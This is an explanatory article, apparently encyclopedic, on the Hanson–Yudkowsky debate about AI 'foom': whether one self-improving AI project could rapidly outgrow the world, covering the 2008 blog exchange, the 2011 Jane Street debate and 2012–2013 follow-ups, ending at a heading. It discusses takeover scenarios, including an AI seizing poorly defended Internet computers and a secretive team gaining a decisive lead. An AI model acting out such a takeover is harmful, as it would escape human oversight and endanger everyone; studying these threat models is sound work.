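# The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on AI takeoff after 2008

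## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed in 2008

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is a long-running argument about what happens once a machine can improve itself. In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued there, mostly in November and December, over whether one AI project could start out insignificant, improve itself, and soon have the power to take over the world. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the exchange with some of the comments that each left under the other's posts. Hanson dates the debate from June 2008 in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, and two of the key posts are from that month. The debate has "a kind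 of iconic status" among transhumanists, people who hope that technology will carry humanity past its biological limits, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a later argument of the same kind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about "foom", in which an AI improves itself and rises very fast from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky defined the term on 1 December 2008. He defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and said the result would be a system "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He also expected the rise to be local, meaning that one project would start with a tiny share of the world's resources and outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part, while Hanson objected to the "local"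 part.

### Common ground, and two probabilities

On 18 November Hanson listed seven points on which he took the two of them to agree. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and people should think about it now. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, though progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Programmers might write it by hand, or engineers might copy it from real brains. Mathematics and deep insight could do better than trend-fitting and crude analogy. Long-term trends gave some guide to the future, though a weak one. Some people should already be working out how to make such machines friendly. (The seventh point was that many people say silly things on the subject, and that one does better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.)

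Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route to machine intelligence would succeed first. Hanson thought the more likely route was the emulation, or em, a computer copy of a particular human brain, which he guessed was two to six decades off. Yudkowsky thought AI that people code by hand was more likely.

Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance at under 1% and said that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%. In the reply that the book reprints, Yudkowsky credited the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not comment on Hanson's estimate of his view. Two weeks later he wrote that a fast, local increase was "likely", so the gap between them was probably wider than the two numbers suggest.

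### UberTool

Hanson opened with a puzzle about an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Some tools help people make other tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves together in a loop. UberTool claims to have found a fantastically good set. It plans to keep its improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

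Hanson's nearest real case to UberTool, his imagined company with a set of mutually improving tools, was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team gave the mouse its first public showing, to a thousand computer professionals, and also demonstrated hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software, because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone who did not fear UberTool should fear a small team of AI minds.

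Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He listed factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead, and he thought one of them, recursivity, separated Engelbart from the human brain. Recursivity is the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into the competitor itself, and a better text editor does not feed back in this way because it leaves its user's brain unchanged.

### Yudkowsky's argument from optimization

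Yudkowsky based his case on the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one, since it produces very improbable arrangements of atoms, such as cats. Human thought is another, and it works much faster. Yudkowsky argued that in both, the optimizer stays almost unchanged while its products accumulate. Selection built the brain, brains invented science, science produced knowledge of gravity, and engineers used that knowledge to design bridges, but the bridges did not rewire the brain.

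An AI could use the results of its work to improve its own mind. Suppose someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. That looks like an ordinary programming task, but if the AI stores its own memories by the old method, it can install the new one and think better on its next task.

Yudkowsky's mathematical illustration was a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year collects money at a steady rate:

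y = m · t

Someone who puts the interest into more bonds earns in proportion to what he already has:

dy/dt = m · y, and so y = e^(m·t)

In general, recursion replaces an equation of the form y = f(t) with one of the form dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such equations to describe a real AI. He drew a qualitative conclusion from them, that past growth curves are a poor guide to the future because the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacks.

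Self-improvement does not always keep going. An optimizing compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, gets only one boost from being run on its own code. EURISKO, a 1980s program by Douglas Lenat that rewrote some of its own rules, improved a little and then stalled. Yudkowsky compared the threshold for runaway growth with that of a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its starting size after ten thousand rounds, but at 1.0006 it grows about four-hundredfold. He argued that a self-improving AI should likewise "flatline or FOOM", because a smooth and moderate climb would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

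Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that returns do not fall off sharply. Natural selection acted on hominid brains with roughly constant pressure and no insight, and progress did not slow down. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. He also described factors that could speed up an AI's progress without recursion. An AI might seize thousands of poorly defended computers on the Internet, and transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

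The argument from brain sizes is weakest where it moves from evolution to design. Even if evolution met no barrier on the way to the human brain, deliberate engineering might, a possibility Yudkowsky acknowledged as a "small conceivable loophole". Hanson said he had yet to comprehend the argument. When Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has plenty of visible flaws to correct, Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy and still have no idea how to make a car.

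### Hanson's argument from growth

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth, which he saw as a series of growth modes, long periods with a roughly steady growth rate, separated by rare jumps. The last three jumps were the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago, and industry about two hundred years ago. Animal brains, some 600 million years ago, were perhaps an earlier one. From the spacing and size of these jumps, he inferred that another might come within a century. It would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month.

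Hanson expected an upheaval larger than the Industrial Revolution, but one in which the whole economy speeds up and no single project leaves the rest behind. The ancestors of present life seem to have wiped out every rival form of life on Earth, and humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads. Hanson thought this was because their neighbours could see what they were doing and copy it, and he expected advances in AI to spread in the same way.

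Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's series of growth modes depends on its causes staying in place. Human engineers, all thinking at the same speed, produced Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing hardware, so he argued that nobody should extend that curve past the point where much faster minds do the engineering. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes broke off, and Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. Yet Hanson put the probability of a sudden takeover by one AI at under 1%, which means this estimate rested on more than the growth series. The rest of his case relied mostly on his view of how innovations spread.

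Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. He reasoned that if changes in the optimizer itself matter most, the great accelerations should follow inventions like writing and science. But writing appeared at about the same time as farming and can hardly have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his theory. It had not occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation, and he wanted to track how fast new designs appear, which affects population and output only through a long chain of causes. That defence is reasonable, but it left few ways for the historical record to prove the theory wrong, and Hanson said he hoped there were other data behind it. Hanson also thought Yudkowsky's equations left out too much. He argued that dozens of factors speed one another up in a real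 economy, that the combined result is usually ordinary exponential growth, and that a foom would need one loop far stronger than everything that damps it.

### Whose concepts to trust

This dispute stemmed from a difference in method. Hanson relied on concepts that thousands of researchers had used for decades to study growth and innovation, and he said Yudkowsky relied on concepts he had worked out for himself. It is easy to invent a new concept that makes sense of a distant event, so Hanson wanted people to test new concepts first on nearby cases, where they know enough to catch a mistake.

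Yudkowsky answered that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category begs the question. For a new kind of event, he thought, one has to look at the causes and accept loose conclusions where the considerations strongly favor one side. He also proposed a good test of Hanson's rule, asking whether anyone could have used it to foresee human intelligence with only concepts validated before humans existed. Hanson conceded that such observers might well not have had enough to go on. This shows that the rule can miss the largest events, but it doesn't support any particular theory about the next one.

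### Architecture, content and sharing

By 7 December Hanson had come to think that "the real sticking point" was locality, and that locality depended on how minds improve. He distinguished a mind's architecture, its general design, from its content, the knowledge, skills and specialised routines it has accumulated. He argued that if AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers share standards and build on one another's work, the whole sector may grow very quickly, but it is hard to see one project pulling far ahead. A local explosion would need many powerful architectural insights in a row. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he thought "nowhere near enough" to take over the world.

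Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO, in which people typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and Hanson found that plausible. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He said its facts were English words in a tree structure and gave the machine no more understanding than a tape recorder has. He held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight, so a well-designed mind could learn what it needed from a few programmer-teachers and, later, a mass of electronic data. The two partly meant different things by "content". Hanson explained that he meant anything that helps a mind focus its attention well, including what evolution has built into a baby, and had never meant only sentences about the capital of France.

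Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they learn. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so the two end up with different internal languages. Different architectures would make sharing even harder, so improvements would tend to stay where they arose. He noted that AI programmers at the time could get raw data from others but almost never ready-made thoughts. Hanson attributed this to academia, where researchers gain by writing papers on incompatible systems. He said commercial software firms work much harder to match standards and share code.

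The same disagreement arose over ems (whole brain emulations). Hanson expected the leading em project to be not much more than a year ahead of its rivals, and most gains after that to come from many small economies. Shulman objected that the first successful team could copy one loyal expert a million times, creating a workforce with identical aims that would be more cohesive than any cartel in history. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united, noting that even twins fight.

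Hanson and Yudkowsky ended closer on speed than they began. On 10 December, Hanson understood Yudkowsky's claim as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound right. He pictured some years of human work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before it reached nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule), and more after that. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. That is within the "few years at most" that Hanson allowed for the next transition in his own account. They still disagreed about who would own the growth, which depended on four questions that came up again in later rounds of the debate.

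1. **Architecture or content?** A machine that mastered many kinds of work after little teaching would favour Yudkowsky. One that got better only as people gave it more knowledge would favour Hanson.
2. **Few insights or many?** Here the evidence is the history of AI itself, and whether its large gains trace back to a handful of ideas or to thousands of refinements.
3. **Shared or private gains?** This depends on how quickly rivals can copy an advance, or buy it, before the leader has used it to make the next one.
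4. **Which past events to reason from?** Forecasters call the set of past events from which one predicts a new one a reference class. Hanson's held the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky would compare a self-improving AI only with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and only for its size.

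## The 2011 debate at Jane Street Capital

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky continued their argument in person, in a ninety-minute debate at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. Hanson wrote on Sunday 3 July, in the Overcoming Bias post *Debating Yudkowsky*, that it had taken place on Wednesday, which was 29 June. (The LessWrong wiki's page on the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate gives "Wednesday June 30", but that day was a Thursday.) The audience voted before and after the debate, and began asking questions once the two men had argued for a while.

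Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. In Hanson's written version, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry did. Neither speaker could quite remember the wording when the moderator asked for it, and at the event Hanson recalled it as "a larger fraction", without the "much".

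The motion was fairly easy to satisfy. Hanson said that Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early but did not take over the world. He estimated that farming spread about half through the first farmers taking over territory and half through locals copying and interbreeding with them. An AI project could do a good deal better than that and still fall far short of ruling the world. But the speakers spent most of their time on a stronger claim, that one small project could overtake everyone else within weeks. A listener could reasonably have voted for the motion while agreeing with Hanson about the stronger claim. One commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* thought the motion was obviously true, but was unsure how much "much" meant.

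### A box in a basement

Yudkowsky described the event he expected as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team, much like the AI projects of the day, combines new deep insights of its own with published ones and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky added that this did not depend on technology speeding up in general, since any steady progress would eventually lead to such an AI.

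Hanson compared the team to a Bond villain, or to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on his own island. He said this made good fiction, but that isolated groups do not out-invent the world. Yudkowsky offered humans as a real example, since one species had beaten all the others. Hanson replied that humans could not share what they had with other species, so the others could not keep up.

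Yudkowsky then argued from speed. He held up a laptop, which ran at about two billion cycles a second, and pointed to his head, where neurons run at about two hundred. If a machine could do what a brain does a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking time since Socrates would take it about eight hours. (The correct figure is about 21 hours, which doesn't affect the argument.) Hanson said that everyone else would have fast machines in their basements too, and that computers had been around for decades without greatly changing the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky said that was because they had been running spreadsheets, not the brain's algorithm. Hanson thought a head contains millions of algorithms rather than one, and that laptops were slowly acquiring them one kind at a time.

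At this point Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was moving between two positions: that no great gap separates human minds from what a machine could be, and that the gap exists but the whole economy will cross it together. The complaint was fair to how the conversation had gone, but Hanson's position was clear enough. He accepted that a machine much smarter than millions of people would be a serious problem, and that growth could become very fast, but he doubted that one team would get there alone. An audience member later got both men to agree that, with all other speeds held constant, a faster rise makes a local explosion more likely. Hanson added that the rise has to be compared with the speed of everything else, because a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

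Hanson also raised a scenario that supported Yudkowsky's position more than his own. An emulation of a human brain is useless until it works, and then it works about as well as a person. If the last obstacle is learning to model brain cells, and computers are already cheap when a team overcomes it, that team could run a great many copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive at that point. Yudkowsky compared such thresholds to a telephone number, where dialling 90% of the digits correctly does not connect the call. He thought the step from chimpanzee to human involved a similar threshold, but Hanson was sceptical.

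### How many insights are missing

Hanson asked the audience to imagine someone who finds fault with New York's roads, subways and pipes and builds a better-planned city in the desert. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city's value comes mainly from the number of people in it and the many specific things they do. He thought the same of minds, whose power he attributed to their content. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

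Hanson's city comparison illustrates his view well but gives little reason to believe it. A new city has to win residents away from New York because they cannot live in two places at once, but knowledge can be copied, and Yudkowsky expected his AI to take what it needed from the Internet. The comparison is a stronger argument against a mind that starts with no knowledge and no way of getting it, which Yudkowsky was not proposing.

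Yudkowsky argued from the size of the genome that the design of a mind is simple. He said that human DNA amounts to about 750 megabytes, that at least 90% of it is almost certainly junk, and that about thirty thousand genes have to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista. Readers debated this in the comments on *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, a write-up of Yudkowsky's side. One objected that DNA outside the genes also does important work, such as switching genes on and off. Another answered that those stretches take up even less room than the genes, and that a comparison with mice showed that natural selection preserves at least 5% of the human genome. Even if the true share were several times larger, the design would still be small.

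A better objection in the same thread was that size does not measure difficulty. A megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to understand than a vast parts list containing ten. The genome argument limits how much evolution can have built into a newborn, which Hanson counted as content, but not how much a person has to learn afterwards.

Yudkowsky estimated the number of missing insights by a rough comparison. He treated Judea Pearl's work on causality, in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, as one insight. He then asked how many more of that size it would take to fill the gaps he saw in *The MIT Encyclopedia of Cognitive Sciences*. His answer was about ten. He was sure that it was more than one and fewer than a thousand, and thought it was probably fewer than a hundred. He admitted that this was more intuition than measurement. (The partial transcript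 drops a "not" just before this passage, so that Yudkowsky appears to expect a thousand.)

A few minutes later Hanson said that a takeover would need many powerful improvements in architecture, all within easy reach. Yudkowsky thought "you just need one or two". This is less inconsistent with his estimate of about ten than it looks, because he thought people still had to make about ten discoveries before they could build a mind, and that one or two more would put such a mind far ahead of everyone else. Near the end he imagined a case in which a secretive team had five insights and industry published another ten. He did not derive any of these numbers, and the argument for a local explosion depends heavily on the estimate of one or two. Hanson had said in 2008 that even twenty would not be enough.

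### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, but some of those areas are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees take no part in the economy, and there is no branch of science in which they outperform humans by knowing more about it. Yudkowsky inferred that a small difference in architecture can outweigh any amount of content.

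His own description could also mean that size explains as much as design does, if humans mostly have larger versions of the same areas. Yudkowsky seemed to see size and design as connected. He said that four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large, and that a brain gains far more from growing than two brains gain from talking to each other. That would favour an AI that could add hardware to itself, but the AI would need the hardware.

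Hanson thought the human advantage was language and culture, which let people pass on what they learned and build on it. He added that most animals refuse to take orders, and that tame chimpanzees could do many jobs. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers teach his mother. Kanzi did remarkable things but did not become a scientist. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson did not answer directly, but said that some laboratory jobs do not need much intelligence.

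### Secrets and leaks

Hanson's case against a local explosion also depended on how well a team can keep its discoveries to itself. He said that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few. Yudkowsky suspected that Jane Street used a proprietary language, but someone corrected him that it was merely esoteric. Hanson accepted that a firm can gain by specialising, but thought it gives up outside help by doing so. He argued that a team alone in a basement would need some other, enormous advantage to make up for that loss.

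Yudkowsky said that companies either publish their research or keep it private. He knew of no three leading trading firms that swapped innovations only with one another. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where companies accept that departing employees will take secrets with them because new hires bring secrets from other companies. Yudkowsky thought this was closer to publication than to trade, and that an organisation willing to pay for secrecy could have it, as the US National Security Agency does. His own institute, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish. The audience laughed, but a small team might pull ahead this way.

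Hanson's best reply was that if one team has thirty insights its rivals lack, and the rivals have thirty that it lacks, no one is far ahead. A single decisive insight is different, because one team may have it for a time while the others do not. The dispute about secrecy therefore depended on how many insights there are, which was also in dispute.

### Yudkowsky's six reasons and Hanson's answers

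Four days after the debate, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the main issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He excluded the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code because every competing AI team would have them. The exclusion is reasonable if several teams reach a working AI at about the same time, but Yudkowsky expected one prototype to get there first and use those advantages against people, whose brains nobody can upgrade. The exclusion therefore leaves out much of Yudkowsky's case.

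Hanson then listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights remain undiscovered, and answered each of them.

1. **People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others.** Yudkowsky had called this general factor in intelligence, which IQ tests measure, "pretty weak evidence". Hanson replied that the correlation might arise because people who are clever in different ways marry each other, because skills support one another, or because brains differ in some overall chemical resource. This meets the point, since none of these requires a special feature of design. The third explanation does leave Yudkowsky something, though, because an engineer could presumably increase a resource that improves all thinking at once.

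2. **People reason badly in specific, repeatable ways.** Yudkowsky's example was the Wason selection task, in which people have to decide which cards to turn over to test a simple rule, and usually choose wrongly. Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it is not clear these failings do people much harm in ordinary decisions. Cheaper computing would make minds more reliable without any new insight. That is a good answer to the claim that flaws point to missing insights, though it leaves open how much better a mind without the flaws would be.

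3. **Humans completely dominate chimpanzees.** Hanson wrote that culture brings little benefit until it has enough support, and that humans passed this threshold thanks to more precise language, free hands and wider ranges. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor work alongside them. This explains the outcome without a great leap in brain design, but it accepts much of what Yudkowsky wanted from the example. A modest change crossed a threshold, and the winners took nearly everything because the losers could not copy them.

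4. **Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists.** People with low IQs cannot do so either, Hanson wrote, and there is no reason to think they lack some special piece of architecture. He again explained chimpanzees' absence from simpler jobs by their unwillingness to obey. The point about IQ is a real answer, and better than the one he gave on the day. It passes over the fact that people with low IQs still learn to talk, while Kanzi, who grew up among humans, remained far behind them.

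5. **The invention of science led to progress in many fields.** For Yudkowsky, the experimental method was a master trick that made it much quicker to produce knowledge of every kind. Hanson replied that science needed enough people in communication with one another, that earlier attempts had probably failed for lack of scale, and that nobody's brain had to change. He is right that science is poor evidence about brains. Yudkowsky's example was about a method, however, and an AI could also adopt a better method. Hanson offered no evidence for the earlier attempts.

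6. **Researchers who aim at general intelligence concentrate on architecture and share little content.** Hanson said that they were a small community and that the great majority of AI researchers collected small insights. He added that academics find it hard to publish small changes to large projects, which discourages them from building up content. This disposes of the argument, because what a few researchers choose to work on is weak evidence of what will succeed.

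Hanson chose the arguments on the list and left out the one about the genome. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* noticed that Hanson usually summarised Yudkowsky's last argument before replying, while Yudkowsky replied without summarising Hanson's. The commenter found Hanson much more effective, but admitted favouring him beforehand.

### Hanson's five reasons that such insights are rare

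Hanson's first reason came from research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In the debate he had mentioned locomotives, which became faster and more efficient in many small steps. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many smaller ones to support them. Since "intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, an insight that improved all of it would be very unusual. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky answered that he too expected small gains, but only after a first round of large ones. The research supports Hanson's view as a starting assumption, but it cannot show whether a machine's first redesign of itself would be an exception.

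Hanson also argued from his three great accelerations in growth, which came with humans, farming and industry. Whatever first changed in humans, he said, did not immediately let the land support more of them, but made that capacity grow faster. He thought farming and industry worked the same way, because each provided a better means of spreading innovations, and he concluded that any improvement in brain architecture must have been mainly an improvement in sharing them. That conclusion is too strong, because a species that became better at inventing things would also show a faster growth rate before it showed a larger population, so the pattern fits Yudkowsky's account about as well.

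Hanson's next reason was the lore of older AI researchers, who see new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. He had spent nine years in the field himself. In the debate he claimed that most senior researchers thought a foom very unlikely, and Yudkowsky said he would like to see the poll. If the important insights were still missing, as Yudkowsky believed, people who had worked without them for decades would probably have the same impression.

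Hanson's fourth reason was EURISKO. Yudkowsky admired its architecture, but Lenat thought it had stalled for lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat had since spent years supplying knowledge to Cyc, which worked less well than EURISKO had. He said the idea that enough knowledge would set off rapid learning had been "incrementally more and more falsified". Hanson called Cyc impressive and said it evidently did not have enough knowledge yet.

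Finally, Hanson claimed that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that recent successes came from combining many small contributions. He cited IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, and the AI researcher Peter Norvig's argument for large amounts of data over elegant theories. This was the most useful of the five because it described how AI was advancing and anyone could check it over the following years. It was also more about hardware than content. Anyone with money can buy cheap hardware, which counts against a small team in a basement gaining a lead, but a richer project could still buy one.

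### The vote

Before the debate, 45 people voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against. The moderator declared that "against" had won, but he called the count highly unscientific and noted that many more people were undecided.

The number of people with an opinion fell from 85 to 65. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson lost seven, which made Hanson the winner. His share rose by less than four percentage points, from 47% to 51%. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that the margin had moved by only six votes while twenty voters had dropped out. The totals do not show how many people changed sides, became unsure, or did not hand in a second sheet.

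Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and wrote that the result was probably weak evidence about him, because contrarians usually win such debates. He had also "won" against the economist Bryan Caplan, where the vote went from 42–10 against him to 25–20. His caveat fits the Caplan debate better, since he began there with few supporters and doubled them, whereas at Jane Street he started only five votes behind and gained none. The ninety minutes of argument probably left the audience less certain, which Hanson told them was the right response.

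### What each man granted

Hanson said at the start that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that Yudkowsky seemed a good candidate. In closing he called the scenario possible but not very likely, this time without giving a probability, and said he worried that it drew attention away from other scenarios, such as emulations. His position had not changed much, since in 2008 he had already agreed that some people should work on making machines friendly.

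Yudkowsky conceded a smaller point to Hanson. Shulman had argued that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. Hanson thought that being a little better at one thing rarely lets anyone take over. Yudkowsky mentioned a study that found some factories were five times as productive as others and that the worst took ten years to go out of business. He agreed that Hanson was right about real life, "but only because the market is inefficient".

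Hanson's clearest shift was over Cyc. In the debate he had explained its disappointing results only by saying that it did not know enough. Four days later, on Overcoming Bias, he acknowledged that Cyc had a great deal of content and still did not learn fast, and he added a second possible explanation, that Lenat had "sought the wrong content or format". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post that scores the two men's predictions, counts this as at least a partial concession. The concession was limited, because Hanson still expected future machines to owe most of their ability to content and computing power.

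## The dispute over analogies and growth economics, 2012–2013

A year after the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky complained about Hanson during an argument with Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had criticised Yudkowsky's institute and proposed that developers build "tool AI", a program that works out a plan and shows it to people without carrying it out. Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 with a long post on the forum LessWrong, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, and they continued the argument in the comments. Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example. He could not understand a dump of its calculations, but it predicts which route will get him to his destination and displays the route so that he can check it. He asked why more general AI should be any different.

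Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain, and also objected to arguing by analogy. In his experience, when people argue that X is like Y and so will do what Y does, the conversation turns into "reference class tennis", because there are unlimited past cases to choose from and everyone has a different favourite. Perry Metzger, whom Yudkowsky had found quoted in an old post, thought AI would bring more of nature's bloody competition. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured Moore's Law, while for Hanson "the one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson inferred from it a fiercely competitive economy of many AIs, with living standards tending toward the bare minimum, and Hanson thought this outcome too inevitable to be worth fighting.

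Yudkowsky contrasted these arguments with his conversations with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher. Bostrom had a more favourable view than Yudkowsky of AI that only answers questions, but the two could make progress because they assumed a particular design and discussed how it would work.

The complaint dated back to at least 2010, when Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* compared Hanson's forecast with that of a LessWrong user. The user had put the "Singularity" in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had allegedly come true 0% of the time. Both men claimed to reason from past cases rather than from the details of AI, yet Hanson expected an enormous upheaval and the user expected nothing.

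One commenter on the 2012 post replied that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too, because he had put AI in the class of things that one should reason about from the details, whatever had happened to similar things before. Yudkowsky then said he recognised the game when everyone had a different favourite class, the new thing was less like the old cases than they were like one another, and people cited their class in a way that discouraged reply. A commenter objected that on this definition only people who are already wrong can be playing. The objection is a good one, because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a self-improving AI differs from farming and industry more than farming and industry differ from each other.

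### Hanson's "useful if weak" prior

In *Foom Debate, Again*, published on 18 February 2013, Hanson quoted the complaint at length and wrote that it did not describe his position well. He did not respond to the remark about living standards. He denied that any hidden natural law makes growth jumps share the same causes or arrive on schedule, and that he had claimed one analogy is true and all others false.

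Hanson made the comparison because Yudkowsky's scenario, if it happened, would suddenly and lastingly increase the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. In the last few million years, only the arrival of humans, farming and industry had done that. Hanson thought these three events supplied a "useful if weak data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate that better evidence could change. He inferred that such events are very rare, that people have shared the gains more equally each time, and that the main cause each time seems to have been a better way of sharing innovations.

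Hanson then turned to the two cases Yudkowsky preferred, the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans, which Yudkowsky counted as changes in the "basic" structure of the world's best optimization process. He answered that one can describe almost any process of biological or economic growth as an optimization process, so the argument depends on which changes count as "basic". He considered this a judgment about similarity, and thought people should train such judgments on research about economic growth. They would study many formal models and their applications to particular places and periods, collect examples of what speeds growth up or slows it down, and keep the categories that prove useful. Someone who had done this could say which past cases the foom scenario resembles and which of its features matter. Hanson argued that economists had tested their categories on real problems,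 while nobody had tested Yudkowsky's that way.

Hanson "fully grant[ed]" that AIs able to deliberately redesign their own minds would be a new factor in the world and could affect how well they improve themselves. But he argued that many dozens of factors had come and gone, or changed in importance, over the past few million years, while growth had jumped only three times. One more factor was therefore unlikely to cause a foom, unless an analysis using the categories of growth economics showed that it was unusually potent.

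This argument is better than the one Yudkowsky had attributed to Hanson, because it starts from a low probability and specifies the kind of evidence that should raise it. But it has two weaknesses. First, it counts jumps in growth, and Hanson himself expected another jump. The two men mainly disagreed about whether one project would capture the gains. Second, Hanson recommended a survey of growth economics without reporting what such a survey finds. He cited no model or case that bears on what happens when minds redesign themselves, although the survey was in his own discipline and the exception he had allowed for depended on it.

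### The question to Kurzweil

Two months later, Yudkowsky (2013) gave his side of the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for MIRI. Most of the report concerns how much a mind gains by improving itself, but one part deals with how to reason about the question.

Yudkowsky began with a conversation he had with Kurzweil in about 2001. Kurzweil had a chart of Moore's Law that marked when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, a thousand brains, and a billion brains, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a curve that human engineers had produced into a period when minds with a billion times as much computing power would be doing the engineering. Kurzweil replied that those minds were what would keep the trend going. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the minds improved, which would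 leave the dates on the chart unchanged.

Yudkowsky thought this put the cause and the effect the wrong way round, an objection he had also made to Hanson's growth modes in 2008. Faster engineers should bring faster doublings, unless the problems happen to become harder at just that moment and by just the right amount. (He added that Kurzweil had been answering on the spot and had perhaps changed his mind since.)

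In the report, Yudkowsky connected this objection to a well-known argument in economics. American economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, the Phillips curve, while the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. The Federal Reserve then allowed more inflation to push unemployment lower. Employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and adjusted to it, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now known as the Lucas critique, that an observed regularity can break down when somebody changes the conditions that produced it. A forecaster therefore needs a model of the underlying behaviour, which economists call microfoundations.

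Yudkowsky contrasted this with the outside view, a term from psychology for predicting from similar past cases. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. Yudkowsky accepted those results. But this year's shopping is very like last year's, and he expected the method to do worse on something whose causes differ from those of all the earlier cases.

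### Doublings that add up to 36 months

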